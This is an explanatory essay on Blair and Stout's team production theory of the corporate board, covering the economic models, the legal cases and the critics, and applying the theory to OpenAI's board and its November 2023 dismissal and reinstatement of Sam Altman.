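# Blair and Stout's team production theory of the corporate board and the governance of AI labs

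## Why people who produce something together might hand control to a board

A board of directors holds the final legal authority over a corporation. Directors choose the chief executive and decide what happens to the company's assets and earnings. Scholars have argued for most of a century about whom directors should serve, and the usual answer in the United States is the shareholders. In 1999 Margaret Blair, then a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, and Lynn Stout, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a different answer, the team production theory. On their account, everyone who commits money, skill or effort to a public company gives up control to the board, and the board answers to no single group among them. The contributors do this out of self-interest, because few of them would invest if one of the others were in charge.

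Blair and Stout wrote about large listed companies before there was an AI industry. Their question matters for AI labs because the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, operate under legal forms in which shareholders' interests are not the only ones that count.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the board of an ordinary corporation manages its business or directs those who do. The directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care, which means giving decisions proper attention, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense. If directors breach these duties, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the corporation's behalf, but employees, customers and creditors normally cannot.

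A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders to bring such a suit. Its directors also owe duties of care and loyalty, but the state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing them. In a case about the election of a foundation's sole director, the Delaware Courts (2026) called this a "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect a charity's beneficiaries. People who claim a seat on the board can also sue, as three siblings did in *Oberly v. Kirby* when they accused their brother of illegally ousting them as directors of a foundation. Other plaintiffs may have to defend their right to sue. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the institute conceded the attorney general's authority over it but asked the court to dismiss a private plaintiff's claim, arguing that he had no legal right to bring one.

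The public benefit corporation (PBC), which Delaware has offered since August 2013, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The public cannot enforce this requirement. Under the Code, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit, and only shareholders can sue over the balancing. *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. In a listed company worth $100 billion, $2 million worth is enough,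 whereas 2% would cost $2 billion.

In a business corporation, the shareholders are the people who can take the board to court, which might suggest that the board serves them. A large body of economic theory also supports this view.

### Shareholders as principals

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), Blair and Stout set out to replace what they call the principal-agent model of the corporation. In this model, shareholders are the owners (the principals), directors are the agents they hire, and the central problem of corporate law is how to keep the directors faithful to the shareholders.

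Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, trace this worry to Adam Smith, who doubted that directors would watch over other people's money as carefully as their own. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed that the top managers of large American companies often held only trivial stakes in them. They feared that insiders would divert the profits, and looked to the law for protection. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling worried more about perks, such as an overly grand office paid for by the shareholders. It takes very expensive incentives to stop a manager from diverting profits, because he gains the full amount he diverts. But a modest shareholding can be enough to deter him from wasting money on perks, since he may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from each dollar spent. Jensen and Meckling therefore turned to private remedies, including incentive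 pay and the threat of takeover. In the 1980s, 143 of the Fortune 500 companies lost their independence in a takeover boom, and by the end of the century, according to Ma and Shleifer, the radical ideas of the 1970s were conventional wisdom.

The economist Bengt Holmström gives the formal version in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). An agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal sees only the result, which is effort plus luck. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to exert himself. Paying for results does, but it exposes him to luck, and since he dislikes risk, the principal has to compensate him for bearing it. If she could enforce effort at no cost, they could reach the first-best outcome. Because she generally cannot, they settle for the second-best, which is the best contract available given what she cannot see. After 25 years of work on such contracts,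 Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes better not to pay for performance at all.

Applied to a company, the model leads to shareholder primacy, the norm that directors should run the firm for its shareholders' benefit. The reasoning is that everyone else is paid a fixed amount under contract and shareholders get whatever remains, so the directors' only job is to maximize the remainder.

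Blair and Stout accept that agents can be unfaithful, but they argue that the principal-agent model assumes too much about who is working for whom. Its mathematics typically covers agents who fail their principals but not principals who fail their agents. It also leaves out agents whose job includes working out what needs to be done, which Blair and Stout suspect is the normal case in a public company. They add that there is often no obvious principal, and give their own article as an example, since they wrote it together and neither was the other's agent.

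### When nobody can tell who did what

The economics of working together without a principal starts with a 1972 paper by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz. They defined team production as work that uses several kinds of resources, not all owned by one person, and whose product is not the sum of separate outputs. For example, when two movers load a truck that neither could load alone, there is no good way to say how much of the loading each one did, so there is no obvious way to pay them by contribution.

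The team can fix everyone's share in advance, but then each member gets the same percentage however little he works, and he is tempted to shirk. If the members instead divide the proceeds afterward, they will waste time and money fighting over them. In *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs*, Blair finds both problems in the history of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. Two brothers ran it together and apparently understood that their families would split the wealth equally. One brother died young and none of his children joined the business, while the other brother and then his son Arthur T. Demoulas spent decades expanding it. The first family could therefore feel cheated of its half, and the second of the reward for its work. In 2014 the board dismissed Arthur T. as chief executive, employees and customers revolted, and industry specialists put the cost at more than $10 million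 a day. The case illustrates the problem better than Blair's solution, because the board's decision set off the revolt.

Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was to have one member specialize in monitoring the others for shirking. The others get a fixed wage equal to what they could earn elsewhere, and the monitor keeps the remaining profit. Fixed wages leave the workers no profit to fight over, and the monitor has a strong reason to watch closely because any shirking reduces the monitor's profit.

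Having a monitor who keeps the gains works if the workers are interchangeable. Alchian and Demsetz even compared an employer telling an employee to type a letter to a shopper telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell. Blair and Stout object that such workers bring nothing special to the team, so it is unsurprising that the monitor gets all the gains. The monitor must also be able to see who is slacking, and the difficulty of seeing this is what makes team production hard in the first place.

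Holmström dropped that assumption in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border, in *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), restates the task as finding a way to pay team members who can observe only the team's total output, not one another's effort.

Suppose four researchers share a project, and each can add 10 to its output through effort equivalent to a loss of 4. If all four work, they produce 40 and lose 16 in effort, so together they are 24 better off. But if they agree to split the output equally, a researcher who works gets back only 2.5 of the 10 she adds, and loses 4 in effort. Working leaves her 1.5 worse off, whatever the others do. Each faces the same choice, so all four shirk and the output is zero.

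Splitting the output differently does not solve the problem. To keep everyone working, each researcher must receive at least 4 more when output is 40 than when it is 30, or she would do better to slack. That takes at least 16 in extra pay, but the team has only 10 extra. Holmström proved the general result for members who can vary their effort by degrees. Each will work as hard as is best for the team only if she keeps every extra dollar she brings in, and the team cannot pay the same dollar to more than one member.

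The way out is to stop insisting that the team share everything it makes. Suppose the contract pays each researcher 10 if output reaches 40, and nothing if it falls short. When the other three work, the fourth now gains 6 by working and nothing by slacking, so she works. (If she expects the others to slack, she will slack as well. Full effort is a stable outcome under this contract, though not the only one.)

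If output is 30, the contract pays the researchers nothing, but the 30 still exists. If they can quietly share it, each gets 7.5, and the one who slacked does better than the 6 she would have netted by working. The threat of getting nothing therefore works only if someone outside the team takes the money. Economists call that outsider a budget breaker.

An outsider who profits from the team's failure may be tempted to cause it. He could pay one researcher 7 to slack, collect the 30 and keep 23. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) gives this kind of temptation as the reason such contracts are rarer than ordinary supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising. Holmström's outsider must therefore have no control over the team's work. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, also showed that breaking the budget does not generally restore full effort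 when members are risk-averse. Such a team can sometimes do without an outsider by using what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor.

### Why the owner's partner stays away

People make firm-specific investments in a company, which are contributions of money, skill or effort that lose most of their value if the contributor leaves or the firm fails. An engineer may spend years learning a system that nobody else uses. Cash becomes firm-specific once the company spends it on specialized equipment or wages. One shareholder can still sell her shares at a reasonable price, but if all shareholders try to sell at once, they will lose much of their investment. Blair and Stout extend the idea to creditors who spend resources researching a company, and even to a town that builds roads for it.

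Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales treat this kind of investment as central to the problem in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998). In a second invented case, A and B can develop a product worth 100 if each first invests 30 in it, and neither investment is worth anything outside the venture. The surplus, which is what they gain by working together beyond what they could have earned elsewhere, is 40.

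Suppose A controls the proceeds. Once B has sunk the 30, A can offer B next to nothing, and B has no better offer. B expects this and never invests, so the product is never made and A loses out too.

If A and B share control, they may fight over the 100, and the fight could use up the whole surplus. Agreeing in advance to take half each would work if investing were a yes-or-no choice that both could check, and each would gain 20. But people can contribute more or less time and skill. Suppose B can cut his contribution by 10, which lowers the product's value by 15. He saves 10 and bears only half the loss, 7.5, so he cuts back. A can do the same, which leaves them with the same problem as the shirking researchers.

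Economists before Rajan and Zingales mostly recommended giving ownership to the party whose investment matters more, and accepting that the other would invest too little. Rajan and Zingales found that the owner may also invest too little, because ownership gives her power whether or not she does any work. Instead of adding her own effort, she may prefer to profit from the other party's by threatening to sell the venture to someone else.

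They can instead give control to a third party who takes no part in production and makes no firm-specific investment. This person controls the assets, divides the output, and can dismiss either member or break up the team, in return for a nominal share. Even a rather bad third party can leave both members better off. Suppose this one wastes half of the surplus. Of the 100, 80 remains, so A and B get 40 each. Each is 10 better off than if they had not taken part, whereas neither would have gained anything under A's control.

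### The board as the third party

Blair and Stout adapted both models by reassigning the roles. A common reading of *Moral Hazard in Teams* treats the workers as the team and the shareholders as outsiders who collect the leftover money. Blair and Stout put shareholders on the team with executives and employees, because shareholders have also made investments they cannot easily recover. Their budget breaker is the corporation, a legal entity that owns the assets and keeps the returns until the directors pay them out. Rajan and Zingales had treated their third party as a reason for separating share ownership from labor. Blair and Stout find this odd, since shareholders claim the profits and the third party in the model does not. In their own version, an independent board decides what to do with the corporation's assets, and its members usually receive a fixed fee and perhaps some shares.

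One person could not be both Holmström's outsider, who takes the money and must have no control, and Rajan and Zingales's outsider, who has control and must take almost none of the money. Splitting the role between a corporation that holds the money and a board that holds control comes close to meeting both requirements, at least while the directors' own shareholdings are small.

Of the two ideas Blair and Stout borrow, Holmström's still fits their theory less closely. His contract works because the team loses the 30 permanently, but money kept in a corporation is eventually paid out, and the people who receive it are members of the team. If the four researchers expect the board to give them the 30 next year, the penalty disappears. In Blair and Stout's version, uncertainty about getting the money disciplines the researchers, because the directors may give it to somebody else.

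Blair and Stout call this arrangement a mediating hierarchy and the board at its top a mediating hierarch. The board controls the firm's assets, answers to no single group, and settles the contributors' competing claims. In their account, most decisions are made lower down, and the board serves as a kind of internal court of appeal. People have a reason to settle disputes among themselves because the board, though disinterested, may be erratic or ill-informed. The contributors themselves want this authority. Blair and Stout illustrate this with an example from the economist Steven Cheung, who reported that laborers pulling boats upriver in China before communism would hire a man to whip any of them who slowed down.

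Founders who hand control to a board can lose their own roles in the company. Steve Jobs co-founded Apple in 1976, and by 1985 its board had stripped him of his day-to-day responsibilities. He did not return until late 1996.

The theory also does not guarantee anyone a fair share. Blair and Stout require only that each essential member get somewhat more than he could earn elsewhere, and political power may determine how the rest is divided. In the case of A and B, the board could divide the remaining 80 into 48 and 32, and both would still be glad they had joined. However, B's ability to leave protects his next investment much better than his last one. He will not invest 30 unless he expects more than 30 back, but once he has invested it he will stay for a payment of 1, since leaving brings him nothing. He therefore depends on the directors' good faith for a return on what he has already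 invested. Blair and Stout think that directors' wish to keep their jobs and reputations helps, along with legal duties and social norms, but they concede that the economic pressure is "not a tight constraint."

Blair and Stout differ from the "progressive" corporate scholars of the 1990s, who also wanted companies to look after employees and communities. The progressives proposed making directors more accountable to those groups, for instance through board seats or a right to sue. Blair and Stout want directors to be free from direct control by anyone, including shareholders. They believe American public company law already works much like this.

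### Why only second-best

Blair and Stout repeatedly call the mediating hierarchy a second-best solution, in the economist's sense of the best result available when some condition for the ideal one is missing, in this case a complete contract. They admit that a board with little stake of its own makes the principal-agent problem worse. But they argue that even if a lazy or careless board wasted half the surplus or more, the team could still be better off than under one member whose control would scare away nearly all the investment. In the example of A and B, the ideal surplus is 40, the wasteful board leaves 20, and control by A leaves zero.

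The article's evidence that real companies resemble A and B is indirect. Blair and Stout suggest that the dominance of public companies may show how common and costly these contracting problems are. But public companies also give investors shares they can easily sell, and that alone could explain much of these companies' popularity.

Defenders of shareholder primacy, including Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, and separately Jonathan Macey, agreed that people other than shareholders make firm-specific investments, but argued that those people can protect themselves adequately by contract. A could promise B 35 in writing before B spends anything. B would then gain 5, A would gain 35, and there would be no board to waste the other 20. If B is contributing a set of machines with a delivery date, the contract is clearly the better deal. The contract is much harder to write if B is contributing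 several years of research on a problem neither can yet describe, because they would have to say in advance what B must do to earn the 35.

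## Does corporate law work as the theory says?

If no contract can protect a researcher's years of work, a board can reassure her only if investors cannot order it to give them her share of the gains. Blair and Stout spend much of their article arguing that American law already prevents such orders.

### What the law leaves to directors

Unlike agents, who must obey their principals, directors have no legal duty to obey shareholders. A board could refuse to pay a dividend or dismiss an executive even if every shareholder voted to demand it. In *Auer v. Dressel* (1954), New York's highest court held that directors need not act on a shareholder resolution to reinstate a dismissed officer. Blair and Stout therefore compare directors to trustees, who may also have to look after several people with conflicting interests.

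Courts rarely second-guess directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a decision stands if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed it was in the company's best interests. If "the company" just means the shareholders, the rule protects only honest mistakes about how to make them money. Blair and Stout argue that judges have given the term a wider meaning, and cite rulings that let directors donate company money to charity or pass up profits to spare a local community.

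One of their examples is the 1989 fight over Time, the magazine publisher. Time was planning to merge with Warner Communications when Paramount offered Time's shareholders more than the market price for their shares. The directors turned Paramount down, citing a "Time culture" of journalistic integrity. They also restructured the Warner deal so that Time's shareholders would not vote on it, and the Delaware courts allowed both decisions.

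Judges and commentators often defend such rulings as good for shareholders in the long run. Blair and Stout doubt that this is true for shareholders at the time, who have just lost a chance to sell at a premium. They think the argument works better for investors who bought when the company first went public. Those investors gained from having a board that could protect employees' interests, because employees who expected no such protection would have demanded higher wages or put less into the job.

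*Revlon* (1986) created an important exception. The directors had favored one bidder over another, partly to protect certain creditors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the break-up of the company was inevitable, their job was to get shareholders the best price. Later rulings applied this duty when one person or group was about to acquire a majority of the votes. Blair and Stout read the exception as tentative support for their theory, because a company with a controlling owner no longer has a mediating hierarch. But the exception is a problem for employees who invested because they trusted the board. A new owner can break the board's informal promises, and the sale is the directors' last chance to prevent this. Employees who foresee this have less reason to trust the board.

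The shareholders' near-monopoly on suing directors is weaker evidence for shareholder primacy than it seems. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must usually ask the board to sue first, and a committee of disinterested directors can sometimes end the case. Any damages go to the company, which also makes creditors and employees safer. Blair and Stout add that these suits succeed mainly when directors have enriched themselves at the company's expense, which hurts everyone on the team. They would not let every group sue, because each could then threaten a lawsuit to extract a larger share of the surplus.

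Shareholders also elect the directors. But in a company with thousands of small shareholders, anyone who studies the candidates does all the work and gets a tiny part of the benefit, so most shareholders vote as management recommends. The board can nominate candidates and spend the company's money on soliciting votes for them. Blair and Stout write that, in effect, "boards elect themselves." Shareholders can propose changes to the bylaws, but on mergers and most other fundamental changes they can only accept or reject what the board puts to them. Blair and Stout also see a use for these weak votes. Somebody has to choose the directors, and because shareholders mostly want a higher share price, they are less likely to fight among themselves than a mixed electorate of executives, workers and lenders.

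All this is good evidence that directors are free from shareholders' orders, but it doesn't show what the freedom is for. Some defenders of shareholder primacy conclude from the same rules that states competing for incorporations have given directors too much freedom. A board that is free from shareholders may also be controlled by the chief executive. Cheffins (2014) reports in *The Team Production Model as a Paradigm* that in the 1950s and 1960s, nearly half the directors of American public companies were executives of the company, and less than a quarter were genuinely independent. The law already put boards in charge at the time, but few of them could have impartially settled a dispute between the executives and anyone else.

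### Why directors might use their freedom well

Blair and Stout ask, "If directors are despots, why should they be benevolent?" They answer by citing directors' self-interest, a legal ban and social norms.

Directors generally want to keep their jobs. If they push an essential group too far, it will leave and the team may fall apart, in which case the directors will lose their jobs. They may also want a good reputation, since it can bring invitations to join other boards.

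The duty of loyalty includes a ban on self-dealing, which means directors may not take the company's assets or business opportunities for themselves. Blair and Stout compare this with the rule that a nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that donors and clients trust nonprofits because this rule stops directors from pocketing what they fail to spend on the service. Similarly, a company director who cannot take the surplus for herself has less reason to cheat the people who produced it.

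The comparison is imperfect because a company's directors may pay profits to shareholders and may be shareholders themselves. Blair and Stout noted in 1999 that companies were increasingly tying directors' pay to the share price. If a director paid in shares votes to move $1 million from staff bonuses to dividends, she gets a little of it without breaking the rule against self-dealing. The rule also doesn't cover benefits other than money. Directors can spend company money on a lavish headquarters or give it to their favorite charities, and courts will normally treat these decisions as business judgment.

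Blair and Stout therefore also rely on norms of fairness and trust. The economist Oliver Williamson thought that what people call trust in business is only a calculation about whether the other side will cheat. Blair and Stout answer that a norm is useful because it can restrain a director when the calculation favors cheating. *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board* (2001) draws on social science research showing that some people are trustworthy even when nobody would punish them for cheating. Blair and Stout add that such behavior depends on social signals. Telling directors year after year that they work for the shareholders could therefore weaken the norm, even if the law stayed the same.

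### The limits they set

The theory is meant for public companies with widely scattered shareholders. In a private company, a few people usually own most of the shares, control the board and help run the business. Blair and Stout suggest that a founder who supplies most of the ideas and money will prefer to keep the company private. She may decide to go public, as a way to limit her own power over the company, when she needs a large commitment from outside investors or professional managers.

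The theory does not cover every listed company, however. In note 74 of the article, Blair and Stout class a company as private if the public nominally holds it but one shareholder or group effectively controls it. A listed company whose founder can outvote all other shareholders through special shares would therefore fall outside the theory.

The legal scholar John Coates argued in 1999 that very few boards were independent enough to fit the theory. Gubler, in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, thinks the number is probably much greater now because of reforms that came with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate governance and accounting. Stock exchange rules also require independent directors.

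The theory doesn't promise anyone an equal or fair share of the surplus, so it is compatible with large shifts in who gets what. The Dow Jones index rose from 884 at the end of 1982 to 7,909 at the end of 1997, while employees' relative returns seemed to shrink. Blair and Stout offer two explanations. Shareholders may have gained political strength as pension and investment funds grew and unions declined, or boards may have had to pay investors more because capital could now earn more abroad. A mediating board could have acted this way in either case, so it is hard to refute the theory by looking at who got the money. Better evidence against it would be an essential group that stopped investing because it no longer trusted the board.

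For reasons of efficiency, Blair and Stout oppose giving more control to either shareholders or other groups. They leave open whether giving employees votes or board seats might be fairer. They also note that when voting rules let rival shareholders in a private company each elect directors, those directors act more like legislators fighting for their constituents than like disinterested trustees.

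### What the board should aim at

In their 2001 article, Blair and Stout propose that directors should maximize the sum of the interests of all the groups that bear the company's leftover risks and have a claim on its leftover earnings. In their 1999 article, they call this sum the team's "joint welfare."

This standard can give a clear answer. Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and owes its creditors 90, which leaves 10 for the shareholders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of turning the assets into 150 or nothing. The shareholders would like to take it, because they would get either 60 or nothing, which is worth 30 on average. But the average value of the creditors' claim would fall from 90 to 45, and that of the whole company from 100 to 75. In a 1991 case, *Credit Lyonnais*, a Delaware court upheld a board that had refused a risky strategy of this kind. The company was still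 solvent, and the judge wrote that the board owed its duty to the corporate enterprise and was not merely the shareholders' agent.

But a mediator mostly divides things, and the standard is much less helpful for that. If the board moves 10 from the employees to the shareholders and nobody changes their behavior, the sum stays the same. To judge that transfer, the directors would have to predict whether the employees will invest less next time and put a value on an engineer's years of specialized learning, which has no market price. As Cheffins notes, Stout conceded in a 2012 book that theories like team production do not always give directors clear guidance about the company's goal.

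Blair and Stout partly answer this by pointing out that trustees with several beneficiaries also have to make such judgments, and that the share price is one imperfect indicator of the total surplus. More importantly, they think it may be enough for a board to prevent extreme abuses. This is a reasonable defense of having a board, but it gives a conscientious director little help in choosing among the many divisions of the surplus that would keep everybody on the team.

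Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law scholar, agrees with Blair and Stout that the board should govern the corporation, but his theory of director primacy requires it to do so for the shareholders. In Gubler's summary, Bainbridge argues that other groups are better able than shareholders to protect themselves by contract, that some of them, such as labor, have more political influence, and that letting boards weigh everyone's interests would invite misconduct. The worry about misconduct is the most serious, because a director who may serve anyone can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gained from it. Cheffins reports a similar view from Jonathan Macey, who values shareholder primacy as a benchmark for spotting self-serving managers, though he does not believe the law requires it.

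Gubler finds it odd that Bainbridge defers to boards on nearly everything but distrusts them as soon as they consider the firm as a whole. The two attitudes are easier to reconcile than Gubler allows. Outsiders can more safely give a board wide discretion if they can check the results against a single number, which they can do with a share price but not with joint welfare.

Gubler sides with Bainbridge on what boards actually do. He thinks Blair and Stout are right about who makes the decisions but almost certainly wrong about what the decision-makers aim for. Executives receive much of their pay in shares, lawyers keep reminding directors of their duties to shareholders, and a company with a low share price risks a takeover. Some recent Delaware rulings also support this view. In *Team Production Theory Across the Waves*, Cheffins and Williams cite *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 judgment that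 directors must "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders."

The rulings are weaker evidence than they look. The eBay case was about Craigslist, which had only three shareholders, and Blair and Stout had already argued that cases about private companies prove little about public ones. They were responding to *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), in which Michigan's highest court declared that a business exists mainly for its stockholders' profit. The two sides also disagree about what some rulings show. Blair and Stout cite *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) as a case in which directors could put a community ahead of profits, while Gubler lists it among cases in which courts told boards to maximize shareholders' profit. Both readings are possible because courts can praise shareholder value and still decline to enforce it.

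### When shareholders have more power

The claim that shareholders' votes are "almost meaningless" has held up less well. Activist hedge funds buy a stake in a company they consider badly run and then press for changes, such as a share buyback or the sale of a division. According to Cheffins, they ran campaigns at more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 index between 2009 and 2014. In 2013 they won at least a partial victory in 60% of the contested board elections that went to a vote. They gained seats at 18 companies through those votes and on 72 more occasions by settling after starting a contest. Directors of other companies began to assess them as an activist would, before any activist appeared.

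The law still gives boards ways to resist shareholders. In 2014 a Delaware court upheld a defense that the auction house Sotheby's had adopted against Third Point, an activist fund. Sotheby's still agreed to back all three of Third Point's candidates for its board, partly because an influential firm that advises shareholders on voting supported the fund. Bratton (2021) argues in *Team Production Revisited* that the theory still describes corporate law well despite two decades of growing shareholder power. That may be true of the legal rules, but Sotheby's board was not very independent in practice, since it gave up the seats even after winning in court.

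Activism does not refute Blair and Stout's advice, though. They warned that if one group gained power over the board, others would be less willing to invest. Cheffins cites a 2014 report in which the credit-rating agency Moody's said that bondholders faced growing risks because managers who feared activists were paying out cash to shareholders. This supports only part of the prediction, because the report covered lenders' risks rather than what employees or suppliers did.

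British law seems to pose a more basic problem for the theory. Stout herself called the country "a shareholder paradise." The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to other interests. It also leaves the division of power between shareholders and the board to each company's articles of association, which only the shareholders can amend.

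However, British shareholders use this power to put the board in charge. Cheffins and Williams cite a study of 94 of the largest listed companies, all of which had articles giving the board the power to manage. Most of the 94 also let shareholders instruct the board, usually by a three-quarters vote, but shareholders hardly ever try. Shareholders of the largest companies proposed only 13 of the more than 10,500 resolutions put to them from 2013 to 2017, and asset managers backed management's recommendation on nearly 98% of all resolutions.

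Cheffins and Williams conclude that companies can build much of a mediating hierarchy by private agreement, even where the statute favors shareholders. This supports Blair and Stout's claim that people choose to submit to a board out of self-interest. It is weaker evidence that they do so to reassure employees or creditors, since shareholders might hand over management simply because they lack the time and expertise.

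Bratton ranks the 1999 article among the leading theoretical works on corporate law of the past century, but acknowledges that most scholars did not adopt its view. He attributes this more to the scholars' priorities than to errors in the theory. Most of them worry above all about holding managers to account, while Blair and Stout worry about encouraging people to invest in the firm. Bratton thinks ideology heavily influences which worry a scholar puts first.

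### Five tests for a real board

Blair and Stout do not provide a checklist, but their article suggests five questions to ask about OpenAI's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

1. **Do several groups make firm-specific investments?** If only one does, it can own the company and hire everybody else by contract.
2. **Is the board independent of each group?** A formal right to elect directors does not settle this, because scattered shareholders may have the right and rarely use it. It matters more whether any one group can choose, remove or pressure the directors in practice.
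3. **Does leaving cost the members something?** If people can leave without giving up much, including their share of any future surplus, the board has little hold over them.
4. **Are directors barred from enriching themselves?** They may receive agreed pay, but they should not be able to profit personally from how they divide the surplus. The legal ban on self-dealing covers only part of this, so their shareholdings and outside businesses matter too.
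5. **Does the board aim at the team's joint welfare?** Blair and Stout define the team as the people who make firm-specific investments and accept the board's authority over them. Someone who has invested nothing in the company is not on the team, however much its conduct affects her.

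## OpenAI's board, from the 2023 crisis to the present

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the investors. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

No known work explicitly applies Blair and Stout's theory to an AI lab. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, covers a similar subject but cites a later book by Stout, not the 1999 article. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) compares OpenAI's self-appointing board with boards elected by employees, customers or suppliers, but doesn't mention Blair and Stout either. This report's answers to the five questions, as applied to OpenAI, are inferences from the 1999 article, not claims made by Blair and Stout.

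### A charity that controlled a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, with directors who chose their own successors. In 2019, because donations had proved too small, the directors moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that they continued to control. Investors and employees could own part of it, but OpenAI capped their profits, with any excess to go to the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, report that Microsoft came to own 49% and committed up to $13 billion. Microsoft got no seat on the board. OpenAI warned every investor that it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation."

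The cap was loose enough that investors such as Microsoft could earn up to 100 times what they put in, or $1.3 trillion on $13 billion. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in a 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies.

Her email is among more than 200 documents that GeekWire examined, many of them exhibits in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether they had abandoned it. The exhibits give only part of the story because Musk's lawyers picked them to support his case, but they show that Microsoft had more power than its lack of a board seat suggested. According to a 2019 OpenAI memo, investors who had contributed most of the money had to approve any merger, dissolution or change of structure.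 Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto any of these, though it could not appoint or remove a director.

### Five days in November

The board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the company's chief scientist). The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever joined the outsiders against Altman, which gave them a majority.

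They told Altman at noon on Friday, November 17, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One example of what they may have meant is the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier. Toner and McCauley testified in depositions for Musk's case that they had learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about that release.

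The directors had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, only the night before that she would be interim chief executive. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news a minute before the public did. According to the court documents, he heard slightly earlier, when Murati called him 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned that day, and a handful of researchers resigned after him.

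On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers set up a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to take in Altman and anyone who came with him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the whole team would cost about $25 billion, to cover the employees' pay and the unvested shares they would normally forfeit by leaving. On Sunday, OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft.

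On Monday, more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, count nearly 670 from 700. Murati signed, as did Sutskever himself. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

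Employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who now began to pull out and considered valuing the shares at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

By Tuesday, Altman was texting Microsoft's executives about a new board. He asked whether Nadella would accept one candidate, whose name the court redacted, and Nadella answered "No." Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered it "too risky" to let Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, decide Altman's future, but Altman accepted Summers anyway. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter whom the employees had proposed in their letter. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman regained his board seat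 the following March.

### Independent of investors, with a duty to humanity

Few boards have had more formal independence from investors than OpenAI's had in 2023. No investor could elect a director, remove one or sue over lost profits. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally at the company's expense, and OpenAI's rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial interest.

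The board was less independent of management, since half its members were executives. Their presence also gave Microsoft indirect influence. Murati testified that in 2022 the goal people inside OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her they needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. An investor that can set a company's goals through its chief executive has less need for a board seat. By the Tuesday of the crisis, Altman and Microsoft were screening prospective directors, who would supervise Altman.

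Several groups had made investments they could not easily take back. Employees had spent years on OpenAI's systems, and investors had paid for computing that was already used up. The donors are a harder case because they had no claim on the surplus, but they could not get their money back either, and they would lose what they had paid for if OpenAI dropped its mission. When Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, heard in 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered in an email whether the big donors knew.

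The board fits the theory worst in its purpose. OpenAI stated in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Most of humanity has invested nothing in OpenAI and never agreed to let its board divide up what the company produces, so in Blair and Stout's terms, the directors owed their main duty to people outside the team.

During the 2023 crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

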